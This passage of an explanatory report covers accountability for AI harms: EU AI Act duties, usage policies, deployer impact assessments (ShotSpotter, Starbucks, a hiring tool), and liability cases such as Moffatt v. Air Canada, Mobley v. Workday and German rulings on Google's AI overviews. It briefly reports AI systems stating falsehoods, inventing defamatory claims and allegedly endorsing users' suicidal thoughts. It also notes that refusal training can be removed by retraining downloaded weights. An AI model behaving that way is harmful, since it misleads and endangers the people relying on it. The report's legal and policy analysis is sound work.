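| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act, including transparency rules for AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
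| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, listed in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The Act's articles on monitoring and incident reports have little practical effect for now. The EU didn't postpone them, but they concern high-risk systems, and it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

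artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* lists twelve duties for developers of high-risk systems. Besides those above, they include running a quality management system, registering the system, and assessing and declaring that it complies with the Act. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor, so the hiring tool's developer would assess itself.

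Developers are exempt from these duties for any system that is on the market before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers later copies of the same model, so if the developer sells its first copy of the hiring tool in November 2027, it can go on selling that version for years. The exemption may discourage improvements, since a major redesign would make all the duties apply. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in 2030.

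A developer can also argue that an Annex III system isn't high-risk because it doesn't materially influence decisions, such as when it only does preparatory work. This exception is close to the central claim because it makes the developer's duties depend on what others do with the output. But such a system is always high-risk if it profiles people, and profiling would normally include scoring applicants from their CVs or consumers from their payment records, so SCHUFA probably couldn't use the exception.

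Enforcement will depend on national authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum named only five countries, including Ireland and Italy, that had notified the Commission of their official contact points, and three more whose designations weren't final. Until the high-risk duties begin, people in OQ's position have to rely on other laws, such as the data protection rules under which she won her right to an explanation.

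### Usage policies and outside auditors

Developers of general-purpose models set some rules through their usage policies. OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, as revised in October 2025, prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, credit, housing and insurance without human review. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* of September 2025 had stricter conditions for several fields, including law, healthcare, finance and employment. A qualified professional had to review the output before anyone acted on it, and the customer had to disclose that it was using AI. Those conditions applied only to consumer-facing uses, so an employer could argue that they didn't cover its internal ranking of CVs.

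Outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies enforce these conditions. Both publish reports on misuse, but in 2025 these dealt mainly with hacking, fraud and propaganda. A developer can detect some of that misuse from what customers ask the model to do, but it can't easily see whether a recruiter read a CV after the model ranked it, because that happens on the employer's side.

A developer could do more than publish the rule. If a customer ranks 5,000 CVs in a night and has the model write the rejection letters immediately, nobody has reviewed the rankings. The developer could look for such patterns, or require large customers to report how often their reviewers override the model. If it does neither, the policy is mostly useful for showing, after something has gone wrong, that a customer broke the rules.

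Outside auditors may make some of this easier to check. Six US companies have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026, but it is unclear whether these auditors will look at how customers use the models.

### Uses the developer didn't foresee

Developers of general-purpose models can fairly object that they can't test for uses they don't know about. The same language model might rank CVs, write poems and summarise medical notes. It has no single target variable, and no customer has told its developer which groups to compare, so the developer couldn't fill in Scantamburlo and colleagues' table.

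The software firm that turns the model into a hiring tool can do so, however, because it knows the target and can test the finished tool by group. By the same logic, the Act treats a company as the provider of the resulting system if it gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. The original developer must then supply documentation, information about known weaknesses and access for testing, and the 2026 amendments allow fines for a developer that doesn't.

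However, the original developer owes none of this help if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. This seems fair to a small firm that never intended its poetry generator for use in hospitals. But a large developer could put this prohibition in its terms, know that employers use its model to rank CVs, and still leave those employers without the test results they need. Regulators should ask whether a developer that relies on such an exclusion has tried to enforce it.

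The objection is also weaker for kinds of use than for individual cases. OpenAI couldn't have known that a particular employer would use its model to rank CVs, but its usage policy named employment, so it had foreseen that kind of use. The Act similarly covers only "reasonably foreseeable" misuse and risks that a developer can reasonably reduce through design or information. More becomes foreseeable over time, because a developer that has received a hundred complaints about CV ranking can no longer say it didn't expect more.

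The new ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent applies this idea to general-purpose tools. It covers apps built to make these images and image generators meant for other uses. A developer may not sell a generator of the second kind without reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, even if the developer can't predict who the victims will be.

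### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer can't see what people do with it, cut off a customer or recall the copies. This makes most of the work described under "After release" impossible, and a usage policy is only a licence condition.

Open weights also help careful deployers. A hospital can test the model on its own patients' records without sending them to anyone, and it doesn't have to worry that the developer will suddenly change the model. For a model that drafts letters or sorts invoices, these advantages may well outweigh the loss of control.

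A developer that lets others download its model gives up control over how it is run, so it has to do more before release. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation lists measures against the generation of abusive images, but only some of them stay in place after a download. Removing such images from the training data and training the model to refuse requests for them both change the model, so the effects are present in every copy. Output filters, abuse detection and complaint procedures normally depend on whoever runs the model, and a person who wants the images will leave these measures out.

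Even refusal training may not last, because someone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. The ban covers results that people can get "without requiring significant technical modification", but the regulation doesn't settle whether an hour of retraining with a free program counts as significant. If it does, the developer of an open-weight model has little risk of violating the ban, but if it doesn't, refusal training alone probably won't be enough to comply. According to the preamble, what a developer must do about misuse after release depends partly on how it released the system, such as whether the release was open source. This is realistic, since a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it also means that a developer may have to do less about misuse because it chose to release the system in a way that prevents it from correcting problems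 later.

Developers can reduce this problem by releasing a model in stages. They can first offer it only through their own servers, spend several months watching how people misuse it, and publish the weights once they have dealt with the worst problems. This wouldn't reveal every misuse, because some people will wait until they can download the weights, but it would give developers evidence of how well their safeguards work while they can still change them.

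The Act also requires companies that supply components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and help they will provide. Companies that publish free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A firm that builds a hiring tool on a downloaded language model may therefore be entitled to an agreement with the model's developer, even if the developer has never heard of the firm. A developer probably couldn't negotiate one with everybody who downloads its model, so it might have to publish standard terms along with its test results and the model's known weaknesses.

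## What deployers should do

A tool can pass all its developer's tests and still harm people where it is used. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* describes this as part of a "specification dilemma", in which algorithms can hurt people by making errors but also by working exactly as their makers intended. Starbucks' scheduling software did harm without malfunctioning, and ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system that Chicago bought for its police, seems to have done the same. The developers couldn't easily have seen the harm in their own tests because it appeared in baristas' home lives and in the queue for emergency calls.

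From December 2027, EU law will require deployers of high-risk systems to do part of this work. Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the general duties, and Article 27 adds an impact assessment for some deployers. Much of the rest is good practice that neither article requires.

### Deciding whether to use AI at all

Before buying a tool, a deployer should write down what problem it wants to solve, what its staff will do with the tool's outputs, and who will lose out from any savings. Starbucks' software used sales patterns and other data to work out which of its 130,000 baristas each store needed and when, according to a New York Times article quoted in Mother Jones' *How Software Turns Low-Wage Work Into Constant Chaos* (2014). The article described scheduling as a way for businesses to cut labour costs "with a few keystrokes".

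A café that staffs every afternoon for a rush pays people to stand idle when none comes. If it trims shifts to match a software forecast, it saves money, but the staff have unpredictable hours and pay. The New York Times' *Working Anything but 9 to 5* (2014) opened with one such worker, Jannette Navarro, a 22-year-old single mother in San Diego, in what it called a typical last-minute scramble. A manager who had asked at the start who the savings would hurt could have predicted her difficulty without knowing anything about the software.

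Chicago had a better reason to buy ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire. Microphones on buildings and streetlights pick up a bang, software classifies and locates it, and a reviewer at the company checks the result before it goes to the police. Topper and Ferrazares's 2024 draft of *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* cites an estimate that people report only 12% of gunfire, so the police would otherwise miss most of it. But Chicago gave each alert the same priority as the most urgent emergency calls, so buying the system also committed the city to sending officers to about 70 alerts a day. This roughly doubled the number of gunfire reports that needed a rapid response.

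Twelve of Chicago's 22 police districts got ShotSpotter between January 2017 and May 2018. In the journal version of the paper, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) used this staggered rollout to estimate the system's effect, comparing changes in response times in districts that had it with changes elsewhere. For calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%. The earlier draft covered all of the most urgent calls and estimated delays of about one minute for dispatch and two for arrival.

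The delays were longer on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts, so the alerts were probably keeping officers from other calls. Topper and Ferrazares conclude that police departments should check whether they have enough staff before adopting such technology.

### Assessing impacts in the actual setting

An impact assessment is a procedure for making that sort of check before anyone gets hurt. *Assembling Accountability* compares five established kinds of assessment, covering public finances, the environment, human rights, data protection and privacy, and finds ten components that all five share.

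| Component | What the parties need to settle | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Which law or accepted norm stands behind the assessment | The law is vague, or nobody has the money to carry it out |
| Actor and forum | Who answers for the system, and who can demand changes | The same company plays both parts |
| Catalysing event | What triggers an assessment | Exemptions let organisations avoid it |
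| Time frame | When to assess, and how often to repeat it | It comes too early to know the design or too late to change it |
| Public access | Who can read the results | Secrecy or technical language shuts people out |
| Public consultation | Whose views the assessors seek | The organisation listens and changes nothing |
| Method | How to estimate the effects | A checklist never engages with the real world |
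| Assessors | Who does the work | They depend on the company's goodwill |
| Impacts | What to measure, and against what alternative | Some harms fit none of the measures |
| Harms and redress | What happens for people who are harmed | They have no way to report a harm nobody expected |

For ShotSpotter, the police department would be the actor and the city council a natural forum. The proposed purchase would trigger the assessment, and a trial in one district would supply the numbers. An alert took an average of about 20 minutes and 3.35 officers. Seventy alerts a day therefore use

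70 × 1/3 hour × 3.35 ≈ 78 officer-hours,

close to the 75 hours in Topper and Ferrazares's draft. Across 12 districts, that is about six and a half hours each, less than one officer's eight-hour shift, so an assessor who stopped at the daily average would probably have seen no problem.

The average doesn't show that each alert occupies several officers at once. If a district has four officers free and three go to an alert, only one is left for the next two callers. An assessor should model the busiest hours and talk to dispatchers, who know how often they run out of officers. Residents should also have a say, since they will have to wait when no officer is free.

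Article 27 makes an assessment compulsory for public bodies, for private companies that provide public services, and for deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Lender A would have to do one, but an ordinary private employer with a hiring tool would not. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended text, lists what the assessment must contain:

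1. the processes in which the deployer will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use the system;
3. the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of what the developer has disclosed;
5. how human oversight will work;
6. what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for complaints.

Under the Act, the deployer must finish the assessment before first using the system, send the results to the market surveillance authority, and update the assessment when something changes. But Article 27 itself doesn't require the deployer to consult affected people or publish the results. It also allows deployers to reuse an earlier assessment, or one by the developer, in "similar cases". An assessment of ShotSpotter from a city with plenty of officers would cover the same microphones but miss Chicago's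 main problem, which was a shortage of officers.

Organisations not covered by Article 27 can follow ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international guidance standard for AI impact assessments. It covers when to assess a system, who should be responsible, how to document the system's foreseeable benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society, and when to review the results. The standard is voluntary, so a company can follow it without anyone outside the company reviewing its assessment.

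### Do impact assessments work?

The evidence on AI impact assessments is thin. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) asked 38 university students to play machine learning scientists, product managers and user representatives. In small teams, the students spent part of an 80-minute class filling in one of three real templates, from Microsoft, the Canadian government or the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. Half the teams assessed an imaginary video chatbot that interviewed job applicants, and the other half assessed a general-purpose version.

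Afterwards, half the students chose a different value, such as fairness or safety, as the most urgent for their product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and more of them suggested practical steps to reduce harm. They also named problems that nobody had listed beforehand, such as job losses.

The students tended to find the harms their template covered. Five who used Microsoft's template listed stereotyping among their main concerns, and nobody with another template did. Only the American template included questions about children, and several students who used it worried about children. This is encouraging if the template covers the right harms, but a team whose template misses some may still feel it has been thorough. Students also complained that questions were vague and that they got little help addressing the risks they found. Those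 assessing the general-purpose chatbot struggled to answer questions written for systems with a single use.

The study had no comparison group, and Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. The students might have changed their minds just as much after discussing the product for eighty minutes without a form. More importantly, the study measured what people thought, but deployers need to know whether assessments prevent harm.

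More recent work doesn't answer that question either. Data & Society (2024), in notes from its own project on assessments, reported that there were few public examples and that it was still unclear how assessments would work in practice. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, a report by the EU's agency for fundamental rights (FRA), draws on interviews with developers, sellers and users. It warns that the AI Act's broad definitions could create loopholes.

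The longer record of environmental assessments suggests that the forum matters a great deal. In the 1970s, the US government justified the Trans-Alaska Pipeline with an impact statement that hadn't fully examined the effects on Inuit life. Decades later, a court found the assessment for the Dakota Access Pipeline inadequate, and *Assembling Accountability* links that ruling to a halt in the project. In the later case, people who objected could get a judge to examine the assessment. An AI assessment that the deployer keeps to itself will probably have less effect than either.

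### Questioning the supplier

The assessment will raise questions only the supplier can answer, including the ones about calibration and group performance that Lender A needed to ask. A deployer should also ask who produced each accuracy figure. ShotSpotter's maker advertised 97% accuracy for 2019 to 2021, with a false positive rate of about 0.5%, but Topper and Ferrazares note in their draft that nobody had tested this claim independently. Even a perfectly accurate system would have sent officers to dozens of alerts a day, so Chicago also needed to ask how many alerts to expect and how long each would take.

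Some deployers can influence the system's output. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on how to trace fault when AI causes harm, describes testimony by a ShotSpotter analyst in two criminal cases. The analyst confirmed that the company changed classifications "per the instruction of the customer" and that police fairly regularly asked it to search for additional sounds. Police may have good reasons for such requests, for instance if officers have found bullet casings. But they should record every request, because otherwise a court may mistake the result for independent evidence.

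Under Article 26, deployers must use a high-risk system according to its instructions. If they control the input data, they must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. For example, an employer that feeds badly scanned CVs into a hiring tool is partly responsible for the resulting scores.

### Setting and justifying the threshold

A deployer that chooses a cut-off should be able to explain what it assumed about the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to estimate the probability q that a claim is fraudulent. Let F be the loss if the agency keeps paying a fraudulent claim, and W the cost of wrongly stopping an honest one. On average, continuing to pay costs qF and stopping costs (1 − q)W, so the agency should stop the payments only when qF > (1 − q)W, or

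q > W / (W + F).

Suppose, with invented figures, that F is 900. If the agency counts only what it spends on handling a complaint, W is 100 and the threshold is 100/1,000, or 0.10. If the probabilities are calibrated, nine out of ten claimants at that threshold are honest. If the agency also counts what a family loses when it can't pay the rent, W might be 8,100. The threshold would then rise to 8,100/9,000, or 0.90, with the same model and the same loss from fraud.

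Nobody can put an exact price on the harm to a family that misses rent, but if the agency writes down a rough figure, who chose it and whose losses it includes, critics can challenge it. The agency also may not have to choose between paying claimants and stopping their payments. It could ask claimants above 0.50 for documents and keep paying them while it checks.

### Giving overseers time and authority

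Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, though support arguably includes it. Deployers can easily work out in advance whether the overseers will have enough time.

Suppose an employer receives 5,000 applications and its tool scores 4,000 of them below the cut-off. A recruiter needs six minutes to read an application properly, so checking every rejection takes 400 hours. Two recruiters working 40-hour weeks have only 160 hours in two weeks, or 2.4 minutes per application. The employer could assign five recruiters, give the two recruiters five weeks, or use the scores only to decide which applications to read first. Before buying the tool, the employer should work out whether paying for proper review would wipe out the savings.

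Overseers also need permission to change the result. In TechTarget's *Kronos shift scheduling software a grind for Starbucks worker* (2015), Caitlin O'Reilly-Green, a barista in Atlanta, said that when staff raised problems with their hours, managers blamed the software and said they couldn't change the schedule. If she was right, Starbucks managers had no power to fix schedules they could see made no sense.

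Letting managers override the schedule doesn't solve every problem. A barista quoted in a later report in the AI Incident Database said managers sometimes asked staff to take a shift in a tone that made it hard to refuse. Companies that allow overrides should therefore check whose hours managers change and whether those workers agreed.

### Notice, explanation and appeal

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. A deployer that uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that they are subject to it.

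A notice that explains the decision is more helpful than one that only mentions AI. The woman whom the hiring tool rejected could be told that she scored 52, that the cut-off was 60, and that the tool deducted 15 points for her career gap. She could then see that she would have passed without the deduction, and explain that she had been having cancer treatment. She wouldn't need to know how the model works inside. Data protection law gave OQ a right to an explanation of her score, and Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain high-risk decisions.

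Article 26 of the EU AI Act doesn't give people a right to appeal, and Article 27 covers complaint mechanisms only for deployers that have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment. Any deployer whose decisions can seriously affect someone should offer an appeal anyway. The person who hears it should not have made the first decision, and should be able to look at new evidence and change the outcome. If a wrong decision would be hard to undo, such as a decision to cut someone's home care, the deployer should keep the existing arrangement in place until the appeal is over.

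Appeals reveal mistakes only when people complain. Someone who is ill or afraid of her employer may not, so the deployer should also re-examine a random sample of decisions that nobody has challenged.

### Monitoring and suspending

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, they must tell the developer or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents immediately, starting with the developer. Public authorities may not use a system that should be registered in the EU's database but isn't.

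A deployer that monitors only the tool may miss harm it causes elsewhere. Chicago could have checked every ShotSpotter alert for accuracy without noticing that people reporting burglaries were waiting longer for police. The city recorded response times for other calls, but about 45% of arrival times were missing, probably because officers didn't report their arrival. A police department that wants to know whether a new system slows its officers down should fix such gaps before turning it on.

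Deployers will find it harder to learn what a system did if they wait until it is gone. Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract in September 2024. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that response times then fell by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas that used to have the sensors. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* objects that the comparison ignores the seasons, which affect both crime and police response. SoundThinking sells ShotSpotter, but the objection is reasonable. The drop is also about twice the delay that Topper and Ferrazares's draft attributed to the system, so something else may well have changed too.

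Suspending a system can also hurt people. The National Institute of Justice's *I Studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* describes research that found ShotSpotter got police to gunfire faster. Hecke's *Study* (2026) reports on a November 2026 working paper in which six researchers looked at more than 41,000 shooting victims and compared those on either side of the borders between districts with and without ShotSpotter. Victims on the ShotSpotter side were less likely to die, and the difference could amount to 49 deaths a year.

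That difference could be due to chance, and the researchers calculated that settling the matter by the usual statistical standards would take about 87 years of data. They argue that a city can't wait that long and should consider the likely costs and benefits instead. The contract cost about $9 million a year, and the US government values preventing one death at $13.6 million, so preventing one death a year would be worth more than the contract cost. The researchers estimate a 70% to 99.6% chance that the benefits outweighed the costs. The higher figure assumes that ShotSpotter didn't cause more shootings.

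This is a sensible way to reason about an uncertain benefit, but deployers should also weigh harms to other people, not just the price of the contract. Topper and Ferrazares's draft found that ShotSpotter delayed police dispatches to medical emergencies by nearly a minute, and ambulance crews sometimes can't safely treat someone until the police arrive. Both findings could be true, since shooting victims may have gained while other callers lost. A study of shooting victims alone can't show which effect was larger. The draft also found no significant change in the number of victims of gun violence.

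Chicago's voters backed the return of gunshot detection in November 2026 (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). On 18 November the city council told the city's head of procurement to contract with a company to replace ShotSpotter within 30 days, or else give reasons for taking longer (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). If the city buys a replacement, it could change the old arrangement by hiring more officers for the busiest hours, or by giving alerts a lower priority when a district has only one or two officers free.

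The city should also decide now what would make it pause the new system, such as the average response time to other urgent calls staying more than a minute above its earlier level for four weeks. Once the contract is running, the people who argued for it will find reasons to wait for better data. Any deployer also needs a way to do the work while its system is off, because not having one can be awkward, as the Arkansas home-care case shows.

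### What adequate remedy involves

When a deployer finds that it has treated someone wrongly, it should first correct the decision about that person. For the applicant with cancer, that means a fair reading of her application. The employer should then look for everyone it treated the same way. Anyone who had the deduction and scored from 45 to 59 would have passed without it. If 300 of the 5,000 applicants had the deduction and 90 of them scored in that range, the employer should reconsider all 90, even if only one complained. To find them, it needs records of each score and deduction, so it should keep its logs for as long as people can reasonably be expected to come forward, subject to data protection law.

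Finally, the employer should tell the developer about the fault. The employer can help its own 90 applicants, but 49 other employers use the same tool, and only the developer can easily reach them all. A useful report would include the scores for the same CV with and without the gap, so that the developer can reproduce the fault.

Sometimes nobody can identify the people who were harmed. A Chicagoan who waited two extra minutes for the police can't tell whether an alert caused the delay, and neither can the city. Compensating individuals is therefore impractical, and the best remedy is probably to restore the service for everyone in the affected districts.

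In other cases the remedy is a new rule for using the output. In August 2025 Chicago settled a class action over ShotSpotter by agreeing, according to *Operational Agency*, that an alert alone doesn't justify stopping someone or patting them down. The settlement didn't change the microphones or the software.

A promise to change also needs checking. *Starbucks to revise policies* (2014) reported that, soon after the New York Times article, Starbucks said it would post hours at least a week ahead, curb having the same person close a store late at night and reopen it a few hours later, and revise the software to give managers more input. Marketplace's *Starbucks brews changes to its scheduling algorithm* (2014) also reported that the software would become more flexible.

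A year later, a barista said in CBS News' *Is Starbucks shortchanging its baristas?* (2015) that he still didn't have the stable schedule the company had promised. The later report in the AI Incident Database describes one Seattle store that gave two weeks' notice of schedules, while baristas elsewhere had received only three or four days' notice. These are individual accounts and don't show how common the problem was. Starbucks could have found out by recording how far ahead every store posted its schedules and how often they changed afterwards.

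### Can small deployers do all this?

A restaurant with 15 staff has no one to run an impact assessment and little hope of renegotiating a software company's contract. Data & Society's 2024 notes point out that even many technology startups have no corporate responsibility team. ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, reports in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) that its members found the AI Act's high-risk duties disproportionate. ACT has an interest in lighter rules, but small companies do face practical difficulties.

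The EU has responded mainly by reducing paperwork. Under the amended Article 27, its AI Office must develop a questionnaire, including through an automated tool, and deployers may reuse parts of their data protection assessments. The AI Office may also publish free model contract terms, but these are for contracts between the developer of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components. A restaurant could borrow the wording, but it would still have to persuade its supplier to sign. Deployers also can't learn from a simpler form how a tool treats people with career gaps.

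Small deployers could benefit from working together. If an independent test of the hiring tool costs 25,000, a group of 50 employers can pay 500 each. A developer is also more likely to answer 50 customers than one. Trade associations could organise such tests and write standard questions for suppliers. This would work best for tools that many similar businesses use in similar ways, and would be less helpful to a small charity that uses a tool in an unusual way.

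Some checks need neither expertise nor bargaining power. An owner can score the same CV with and without a career gap and compare the results in a few minutes. She can ask the supplier to say who tested the tool and on whom, and treat a refusal to answer as a reason to buy a different one. If no supplier will answer, she can still use the tool to sort applications into a reading order and read them all herself. Reading 40 applications at six minutes each takes four hours.

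## Who is liable once harm has occurred

Even careful companies sometimes hurt people, and an injured person may have to go to court to get compensation. A court asks whether the claimant has proved each element of a particular legal claim, instead of applying the OECD's distinction between causing, contributing to and being linked to harm. The same injury can therefore lead to compensation under one kind of claim and nothing under another.

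### What a claimant has to prove

Negligence is liability for carelessness. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused a loss the law compensates. In a civil case, she usually has to show that each of these is more likely than not to be true.

In a product liability claim, the claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. Liability is strict in principle, so the manufacturer has to pay even if it was careful. But many American courts decide whether a design was defective by asking whether a safer one was feasible, which in practice brings the claim closer to negligence.

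Agency law applies when one party, the principal, has another, the agent, act on its behalf. The principal is generally liable for what the agent does in that role, and the agent can also be liable for its own wrongs. A legal agent is a person or a company, but an AI "agent" is neither, so a court has to look for the people or companies behind it.

| Claim | Against a developer | Against a deployer |
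|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It could have foreseen the harm, and reasonable design, testing or warnings would have prevented it | It used the system carelessly, for instance by ignoring complaints or the instructions |
| Product liability | The system was defective when the developer supplied it, and the defect caused the injury | Usually not available, unless the deployer sold the system as its own or changed it substantially |
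| Agency | The deployer had handed the developer part of its own job, such as rejecting applicants | The party that did the harm was acting for the deployer |

Claims against developers are usually harder to prove. The woman the hiring tool rejected knows which employer turned her down, but the evidence about the 15-point deduction is in the developer's files.

### An airline and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how a negligence claim against a deployer works. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt used Air Canada's website to look for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of getting their ticket. This was wrong, and a page the chatbot linked to gave the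 correct rule. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused a refund.

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. The airline argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

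Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights that would have cost 979.48 at the bereavement fare, so the damages were 650.88. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay 812.02.

In Moffatt v. Air Canada, tribunal member Christopher Rivers held the airline liable because it had been careless and Moffatt had reasonably relied on what its chatbot said. Rivers didn't find that the chatbot had made a contract, although people often describe the case as one in which its promise bound the airline. A customer who talked a chatbot into promising a free aircraft would probably lose, because nobody could reasonably rely on such a promise.

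The Moffatt decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. A company that could show how it had tested its chatbot would have a better chance of proving it took reasonable care. If an outside developer had built the chatbot, Air Canada might have been able to recover the money from that developer, but Moffatt didn't need to identify the developer.

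### A software company as the employer's agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley and three other job applicants are suing Workday, which develops software that screens applications for employers. They allege that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Much of their case is about disparate impact, which doesn't require them to show that anyone intended to discriminate.

American discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday argued that it wasn't the applicants' employer. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the federal court in California agreed that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an agent, since its customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.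 Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that such an agent counts as an "employer" under the federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination.

On this reasoning, whether a developer is the employer's agent depends on how much of the employer's job its software does. A company that sells spreadsheets isn't an agent of an employer who sorts applicants in one, because the employer still decides whom to reject. The developer of the hiring tool would find it harder to argue that it isn't an agent, particularly if it runs the screening itself and returns only the CVs that pass.

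On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin went further and held that an agent is directly liable under California's employment law for its own part in the regulated activity. She rejected Workday's argument that its liability should depend on whether its customers were liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Applicants from other states can also use the law, because they allege that Workday ran the screening from its headquarters in California.

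The judge also let one applicant, Jill Hughes, argue that hiring tools can pick up signs of illness such as medical leave or "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery". The woman with cancer lost her chance of a job in a very similar way, because of a deduction for career gaps.

So far the applicants have only won the right to continue, and nobody has proved that Workday's tools discriminate. In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on age, which lets other applicants join. Workday argues that the federal law on age discrimination gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. If a higher court agrees, the age claims under that law could fail even if the tools put older applicants at a disadvantage.

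### Google's answers about two publishers

In January 2026, when people typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, it suggested "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam", as the next word. Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI overview, a summary that Google's AI writes above the search results. The overview began by confirming that the shop was known for dubious practices, then described subscription traps and advised readers what to do. The publisher and a related company complained to Google on 2 February, and more than three weeks later Google asked them for more information.

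The publishers asked a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), to order Google to stop. The court granted most of the order on 28 May, and it became news in June. German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect participant in any harm a website does, so the operator has to act only once someone has pointed out an obvious violation. The court held that Google was directly responsible for the overview, for several reasons:

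- The overview presented its answer in its own words and with its own structure.
- It contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The page it cited first, a law firm's warning about a different company, didn't mention the publishers.
- Google could have compared the overview with its sources, even without contacting the people who wrote them.
- People can find their way around the internet with ordinary search results, so the reasons for protecting search engines don't extend to AI overviews.

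Google replied that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument because the overview was a complete statement in itself and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. It added that the overview would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. It also pointed out that if Google were not liable, the publishers would have nobody to sue, since no website had made these claims before Google's AI did.

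This last argument matters most for the teacher whom a chatbot falsely calls a thief. But the publishers won an order for Google to stop, not compensation. German law generally requires fault for compensation but doesn't require it for such an order. Google planned to appeal, and the ruling was not yet final when *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported it in June.

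A few days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view in a case brought by a member of a perfume and cosmetics group over AI-generated search content on imitation scents (LG Berlin II, 2026). Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat the summaries as the search operator's own commercial statements, because users understand that the content comes from other websites. The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, because Berlin dealt with trade marks and unfair competition, while Munich dealt with false claims that appeared in no source. When a summary faithfully repeats what a website says, the injured person can at least sue the website.

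Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes German courts as converging on the Munich view, and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Berlin decision doesn't fit that pattern. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may settle part of the question.

*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) combines an error rate of about 10% with more than five trillion searches a year to estimate that 16,000 wrong AI summaries appear every second. This estimate is too high if many searches produce no summary. Most of the errors are harmless, but the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because its AI falsely identified him as a sex offender.

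### Injuries to chatbot users

The suits over ChatGPT involve the most serious injuries, and OpenAI both built and operates the product, so it can't blame a separate deployer. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against the company. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more suits followed on 14 October and that the lawyers expect them to join the same proceeding.

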